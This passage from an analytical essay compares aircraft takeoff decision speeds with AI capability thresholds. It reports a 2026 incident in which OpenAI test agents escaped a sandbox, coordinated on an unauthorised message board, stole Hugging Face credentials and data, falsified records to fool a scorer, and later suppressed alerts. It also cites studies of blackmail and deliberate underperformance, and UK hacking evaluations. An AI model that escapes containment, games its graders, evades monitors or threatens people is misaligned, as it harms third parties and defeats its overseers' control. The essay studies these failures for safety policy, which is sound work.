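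A larger test uses 102 national scores in school mathematics from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model fits the scores closely with three parameters. But many other things changed in schools over those years. Scores also fell only slightly, in the region where the model's curve is still flat, so they can't show whether a collapse would follow further along it.

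K*, the two resting places, the stalled recovery and the gains from 20 percent practice all follow from the shape of the equations. The gains from practice are also consistent with one finding, that students whose version of GPT-4 gave hints instead of answers did no worse in the exam than the others. Park and colleagues call K* a hypothesis. If K is the AI's test score divided by a human expert's, as they measure it, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and the world has been past the threshold ever since. This neither confirms nor refutes the model, because its time steps have no fixed length in calendar time.

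On present evidence, going back gets harder gradually, and nobody has found a point where the difficulty suddenly jumps. It is easy after three days, harder after a year in which people have formed habits and rebuilt software around AI, and harder still once the people who knew how to do the work have retired. Dependence across a whole society could also make it harder to keep control of AI.

That alone would not rule out a V1, because an aircraft's stopping distance also rises smoothly with speed. The sharp limit comes from the runway's measured length. A hospital could set a similar limit by deciding that its doctors must be able to work without AI for, say, a week, and then switching the AI off occasionally to check whether they can.

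## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face during an AI test

A few weeks after Anthropic released and then withdrew Fable 5, OpenAI had to shut down a model it had never meant to release, because agents running on it had broken into Hugging Face, the site where Moonshot publishes its weights, during a test. An agent here is a model that can use a computer and work through a task by itself. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, the agents got into Hugging Face's servers and copied private data and code.

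OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. To see the models' full ability, it left off safeguards that it uses in its products and relied on a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to contain the agents. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. The internal model did most of the damage.

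### From the first message to the shutdown

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet and write files to Hugging Face using exposed user credentials |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and they decide not to stop it |
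| 5 July | OpenAI takes a shared server offline after the agents' activity crashes it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract secret data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
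| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert flags unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| 23 July | OpenAI has locked away the research model's weights |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model that it had missed |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI realised that the attacker was its own models (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

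### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined.

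In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to obtain solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes that counted as correct answers, but they believed the program would also check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

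Faulty tasks were part of the cause. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these were probably impossible, and the 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused for this reason, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part.

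The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents being tested had falsified parts of records, apparently as small trials of a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered records in the transcripts it gave the investigators. One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, the same access as the NTSB, which does not need an airline's permission to investigate a crash.

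### How long it took to stop

OpenAI first noticed a problem six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, when it detected an attack on its own systems. Its alert came eight days and seven hours after the first theft of Hugging Face's data, and the shutdown began 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Much of that day's damage happened between the alert and the shutdown, when agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and took control of the machine beneath their sandbox.

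The theft of Hugging Face's data began at 04:38 on 11 July. If OpenAI had taken as long to respond as it did on 19 July, an alarm would have had to sound by about 23:00 on 10 July to prevent it. Nobody could have known this deadline in advance, because nobody knew that the agents would attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI did have earlier chances to stop the tests with little loss. One of its teams saw the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June the staff on call traced an alert to the right test and let it run. OpenAI stopped the tests on 5 July, but the people in charge did not understand why the message board mattered, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI now says that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response.

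The July repair also changed the server but not the model. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the first board, and training had sometimes rewarded them for unauthorised communication. Rebuilding the server erased their messages but not what the model had learned, and its agents had a new board running about a day after the tests resumed. Similarly, on 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the server.

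OpenAI has since adopted a time limit. When its monitoring system alerts staff to the most severe kind of event, they must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like V1, this rule sets in advance what to do when there is no time to be sure. On 19 July it would have prevented the theft of the 956 passwords and keys, which came two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. The limit would not have been enough at Hugging Face if the alarm had sounded only when the theft began, because agents were sharing the company's stolen credentials 26 minutes later.

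The limit therefore depends on an early alarm. OpenAI says that its present monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would catch something new. OpenAI reported in October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

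### What the companies could restore

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. The company used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI rebuilt its own systems and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

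Neither company could make the copied information private again. Agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and a large private file from a user's account, and had put some private data into public datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, but it was referring to its own customers. Changing a stolen password makes it useless, but there is no equivalent fix for code that someone has already read. OpenAI can delete its copies, but it cannot rule out that strangers copied the private data while it was in public datasets.

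The incident did not pass a point of no return for control over the model, which OpenAI could still shut down and lock away. For the private data, that point came on 11 July, eight days before OpenAI knew there was a problem, so people stopped the incident and repaired the damage too late to protect that data.

Even the reassuring half depended a good deal on luck. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and the attack slackened. The agents were also trying to pass a test, but they had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, which agents set on destroying data could have used to do so. Hugging Face's defences served the same purpose as the cleared ground at the end of the Ypsilanti runway, but Hugging Face had never agreed to provide that protection. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack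 surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### Where the takeoff roll begins

The other reading is that public release is the wrong place for a threshold. The research model strongly supports this reading. OpenAI never intended to release it, so a rule that applied only at release would never have covered it, however dangerous it became.

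The start of the test is a better candidate, but it is still too late. On 26 May, six weeks before the attack, agents wrote files to Hugging Face's systems without permission during training, though no harm seems to have followed. The nearest equivalent in AI to the start of the takeoff roll is when a developer first lets a model act through tools on computers with any route to the outside, including one the developer believes it has blocked.

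OpenAI accepted much of this in its response to the incident. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in tests. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

Release remains a separate threshold, because nobody can recall published weights. A developer therefore needs at least two thresholds, one before testing and one before release. The first is harder to set because the test itself can do the harm, so the developer has to base it on what they can predict about the model before testing it.

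### Two legal answers

Courts and regulators now face the same question of where responsibility begins. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it tested models it "knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment" (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so it can cover a model that nobody has sold. The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

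California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, though it might count them differently. The state also wants an order changing how OpenAI works and the surrender of related profits, which could cost the company far more. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the claim that the attack was foreseeable, and OpenAI's own timeline shows warnings in May and June.

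In Europe the dispute is about whether the law covers such tests. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The exclusion seems to fit a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. It fits less well once the model's agents have reached a real company, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already available to some customers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

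The Commission's AI Office has asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for information, because an Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies and could open formal investigations that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

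### Testing the failure before the model

Aircraft tests can be dangerous too, but manufacturers choose which failure to test and rehearse it before any passengers board. ExploitGym specified what the agents should attack, but it did not include the failure that occurred, in which hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries and left the sandbox together. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the agents got out by combining flaws nobody knew about.

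A developer could rehearse that failure by building a sandbox with a planted way out that leads only to a second closed environment, running many agents in it, and timing how long its staff take to notice and stop them. If the agents can do serious harm in less time than that, the developer is not ready to run the real test. OpenAI has begun adding tripwires to its sandboxes and running regular simulated attacks on them, which would supply part of this evidence.

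The result would hold only for the models in the rehearsal. Further training can give a model the skills to escape a sandbox that used to hold it, a problem that tests of aircraft brakes don't have. The developer would have to repeat the rehearsal as its models became better at hacking.

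## The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests in 2026

A developer would have to repeat such a rehearsal more often if its models were getting better at hacking quickly, but it can't track their progress continuously. A pilot can read the aircraft's speed throughout the takeoff roll, while a developer or a government learns a model's ability only from tests that may be weeks or months apart. This is the main objection to using V1 as a model for AI, because a limit is of little use to developers and governments that can't tell how close a model is to it.

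The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Its hardest tests use simulated company networks, which a model must attack without human help. In April 2026, the best model could sometimes beat a small, weakly defended network. By November, two models were beating a much better defended network every time.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The institute calls its weakly defended network The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model,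 Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never completed the attack.

The institute then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously completed that network, which includes simulated industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

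Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network so far, imitates the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find.

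The institute tried three OpenAI models on it and published the results on 1 December in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
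| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated equipment fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop its models helping with hacking, so the results show the models' abilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Zero Energy had automated defences, but no security team was watching the network or responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models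 had no passwords but began roughly where an intruder would be after first breaking in.

The models had no internet access, which made the hacking harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which could have made it harder or easier, since there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

The setup error presumably helped all three models, so it doesn't explain why only two succeeded. But it makes it harder to tell which skill those two showed, breaking into a network from outside or moving around inside it. The institute plans to test these skills separately in the next version.

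### When the models crossed the threshold

OpenAI calls its highest level of hacking ability "Critical". A model reaches it by meeting either of two criteria. The first is finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The institute concluded that its results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models, mainly on the second criterion. That conclusion takes some judgement, since people can disagree about whether a network with nobody guarding it counts as hardened.

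It is even harder to say when GPT-6.2 Astra crossed this threshold. In one sense it did so during training, when an adjustment to its weights first made such an attack possible. Nobody knows when that was, and OpenAI may not have been training the model to hack at the time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of models' general progress in programming and working independently.

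An ability in a model's weights has no effect until somebody gives the model the tools, time and instructions to use it. The institute gave a pre-release version of OpenAI's model all three between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI may have done so earlier in its own tests. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November with tighter safeguards than the tested version had, and announced its Critical rating at the same time. The institute's results came out two weeks later.

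The risk of harm depends on when somebody could first have used the ability, whether or not anyone had tested for it. A rule can take effect only once somebody knows, or at least suspects, that the model has the ability. A rule that depends on a test result will therefore always take effect late, by an amount nobody can measure.

OpenAI partly avoided this problem with GPT-6 Astra. Before releasing it, OpenAI said that the preliminary test results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", and it stepped up testing of its safeguards and security. A developer that acts on a suspicion will sometimes add protections that a model didn't need, but it avoids treating a model as safe only because the tests are unfinished.

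The Emirates crew at Melbourne had an accurate speed reading but the wrong threshold. AI developers have the opposite problem. They can at least write their thresholds down, but their readings are uncertain for several reasons.

### Gaps between tests and small samples

The newer version of Mythos Preview shows that ability can change between tests. It had the same name as the version the institute had just reported on, and Anthropic had not announced a new model. Anyone relying on the first result would have believed that no model could complete Cooling Tower.

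How much an old result understates current ability depends on the pace of progress, which is uncertain. The institute measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over six months, the length would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the first rate and 2.4 at the second.

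Small samples add a second kind of error. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. The older version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 out of 10 attempts, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 65 percent. The newer version completed it in 6 out of 10, which gives an interval of 26 to 88 percent. If the two versions had been equally good at the task, chance alone would have produced a difference this large about 37 percent of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which is better evidence that it had improved.

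Even 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 percent. Failures can mislead more seriously, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35 percent of the time, and a tester could easily conclude that it can't do the task.

This is the easiest error to reduce, because testers can run the test more often. At $168 a run, a hundred runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $17,000.

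### Abilities that a test doesn't bring out

More runs don't help if every run limits the model in the same way. Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task. The institute sets the cap at 2.5 million when it estimates task length, so that it can compare new models with old ones. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, but not the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

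The model already had the ability, and only the cap hid it. The institute knew this because it tried both settings, but testers don't always know which setting is limiting a model's performance. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached a cap of 100 million tokens. The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

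These errors mostly understate what a model can do. A completed attack proves that the model can carry it out under those conditions, but a model that fails may still be capable of it. The institute therefore calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". Similarly, a pilot whose airspeed indicator could read too low by an unknown amount, but never too high, would have to treat every reading as a minimum.

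The test can also be too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even under the cap, so those tasks can't measure any ability beyond that level. Zero Energy took five months to build and reached the same limit the first time the institute used it. The two Astra models no longer differ in success rate, but they still differ in time and cost. The newer one was almost three times as fast.

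### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email and let it discover that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded in its written reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was in a test.

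The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The researchers did not choose what the model believed, so something else about those runs may have affected both its belief and its behaviour. The comparison also concerns what a model chooses to do, rather than the abilities that define a capability threshold.

*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can lower its score on purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet normally got 99 percent of the paper's multiplication problems right, but its accuracy fell to 34 percent when it had read in a document that a score above 50 percent would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. The researchers had planted the document, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models do this in ordinary tests.

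Holding back can make a model fail a test it could have passed, but can't make it pass a test it would otherwise fail. The possibility that a model held back therefore matters for reassuring results, which a developer would rely on to continue, but gives no reason to doubt the alarming Astra results.

### The best attempt and the worst

Testers must also decide which attempts count. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants. With four tries at a group, all five got at least one right answer in every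 group.

Most of this fall comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gives four right answers in a row about 89 percent of the time. The researchers also chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at everyday tasks. The weaknesses are uneven, since 73 percent of the wrong answers involved interpreting images.

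An attacker who can try again needs only one attempt to succeed. If Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones is the 3 in 10 it scored, ten tries would produce at least one success about 97 percent of the time. This assumes that failed attempts carry no penalty, as in the institute's networks, where models weren't penalized for setting off alerts. In a defended network, the first failure might get the attacker locked out.

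Showing that a system is safe to use requires knowing how it performs at its worst. A medical assistant that is right 97 percent of the time may still be wrong for several patients a day. The earliest point at which a developer can safely continue therefore depends on how reliably the model and its safeguards behave, while the latest point at which the developer can safely stop depends on the most the model can do. An average score measures neither, so a developer looking for an equivalent of V1 would need to test both.

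### How steady progress can look like a jump

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate on Zero Energy went from nothing to 100 percent. A change like this looks like a sudden leap in ability, but small improvements can produce it when a task has many steps and one failure ruins the whole attempt. If a model completes each step with probability p, and failures are independent, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. For a task of 50 steps:

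| Reliability on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 95 to 99 percent increases success on the whole task more than sevenfold. On the 32 steps of The Last Ones, the two Mythos results of 3 in 10 and 6 in 10 correspond to success rates of about 96.3 and 98.4 percent per step.

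Real attacks don't follow the formula exactly. Some steps are harder than others, and a model can often notice a mistake and try something else. The formula predicts that a model with a 96.3 percent success rate per step will complete about 18 steps on average before its first failure, but the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. It apparently failed later than a constant error rate would imply, though ten attempts are too few to be sure.

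Researchers argued about the same calculation in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On arithmetic problems, for example, models scored close to zero up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

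Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the sharpness came from the scoring. A sum counted as correct only if every digit was right, so small errors compounded, as they do over 50 steps. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. With enough questions, some small models that had seemed to score zero did better than chance.

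A jump that is hard to see coming for the reason given in the reply can still do harm. Someone trying to steal a company's data needs the whole attack to work, so a model that fails at the last step is of little use to them. When harm requires complete success, the danger can rise as steeply as the score.

Counting the steps a model completes can give warning before any model finishes a whole attack. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, but it averaged 16 of the 32 steps. A tester who recorded only complete attacks would have recorded no progress until Mythos Preview succeeded.

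Other tests also show a smaller change between the two OpenAI models than Zero Energy does. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives their success rates on a set of challenges involving real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. But the model clearly had much of the relevant skill before GPT-6 Astra arrived, and its failure on Zero Energy hid that.

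### How far the trend gives warning

If AI ability grows steadily, a developer may be able to predict when it will reach a threshold, much as a pilot can anticipate V1 from the rising airspeed. The best evidence of steady growth comes from combining many tests, which averages out the jumps in each. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years.

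The institute's estimate that task length doubled every 4.7 months also looked stable for a time. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when the institute left out any one of the models then available. METR's measurements of task length for programming in general imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

Recent models have nevertheless exceeded these trends. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, above what the earlier trend predicted and five points above the previous record. At 14 points a year, five points equal about four months of progress. On a version of the index limited to hacking, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

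A smooth index is also of limited help in predicting when a model will cross a threshold, because thresholds concern particular abilities. A developer who knows that the index will rise by 14 points next year still can't predict which month a model will first break into a hardened network. The developer would also need to know what score such an attack requires, and can learn that only after some model has succeeded.

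A forecast that is wrong by a few months may still be good enough for a developer that can switch off a hosted model within hours, but it is less useful to organisations that have to defend themselves against the next model. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in AI changes the risks for every organisation. The institute needed five months to design, build and secure one network smaller than most companies'. If a model with Zero Energy's level of hacking ability arrives seven months early, a company that had planned five months of similar work to finish just in time will not have started.

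## OpenAI's November 2026 proposal and earlier capability thresholds

Since 2023 the largest AI companies have published lists of abilities that would oblige them to act, so that they don't have to invent a rule after a worrying test result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these safety frameworks identify in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. They are the closest existing AI practice to setting V1 before the takeoff roll. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a single measure that all developers could use to set limits together.

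### What each threshold requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability and sets two levels for each:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes one without human help |
| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets, by itself |
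| AI research | Is worth a good mid-career research engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Automates AI research fully |

At the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing the model. Until it has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development". OpenAI can end the halt by writing an adequate standard and meeting it.

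OpenAI's own staff make all of these judgements. Automated tests produce a report, and a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework*, the group only advises and the company's leadership decides. A committee of the board oversees the process. The advisory group may ask outside experts for an opinion but isn't required to.

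A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is meant to satisfy Californian and European law. It describes its top level of hacking ability in almost the same words as Critical, but counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It requires OpenAI to hold back a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and OpenAI again decides what is acceptable.

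Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, before the company publicly releases a model that has reached one, it must review a written argument that the model's safeguards are adequate. The same version extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Here too, the usual requirement is to add safeguards.

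### Weaker promises to stop

Anthropic made the firmest early promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced the company's safeguards. In May 2025, it applied a threshold as a precaution, putting stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. In its new policy, the company described delaying development if it both led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan argued that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone.

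OpenAI's commitments also became more conditional. Its first framework, from December 2023, graded the risk that remained after safeguards and barred further development of any model still graded Critical. The 2025 version relies more on judgement. It also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

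There is a reasonable case for these changes, because if one careful company stops, others may soon develop the same capability with weaker protections, and the world may be no safer. But a company that expects its rivals to continue will nearly always find that its condition for stopping has not been met.

### What happened when a model reached Critical

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical threshold on 6 August 2026, when it concluded from early tests that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and let the rest continue.

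OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the monitoring controls alone needed about a fifth as much computing power as the work they monitored. A significant number of jobs were still on hold on 18 August. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, which it had paused after the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During the new test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by human experts, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when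 someone opened a file in a well-defended browser.

In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. In a test of tricks for getting hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and other layers of protection backed up the refusals. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. This resembles evidence for an earliest safe continuation, because OpenAI tested for a specified failure before going ahead. However, OpenAI designed and graded the tests itself, and Astra might have left the decoys alone because it recognised them.

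OpenAI went from suspecting a Critical ability to approving the model for release in under four weeks. Some development of Astra continued throughout, so it is hard to say that OpenAI honoured the duty to halt, unless one counts the controls it introduced in those weeks as the standard that the framework required.

OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to revise the document before any model became Critical. On 18 August the revision was still under way, and most of the thresholds dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had known for more than two years roughly where the threshold would be, but reached it without having decided what to do then. It is also unclear who was responsible for the framework, because the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI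 disputes this. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) gives both accounts.

### The proposal of 30 November

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

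They want an agreement because a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors. OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and they write that this came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) more bluntly called the essay a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

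OpenAI's proposal names a measure, perplexity, while most proposals of this sort name none. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for that measure eight days earlier.

### How perplexity works

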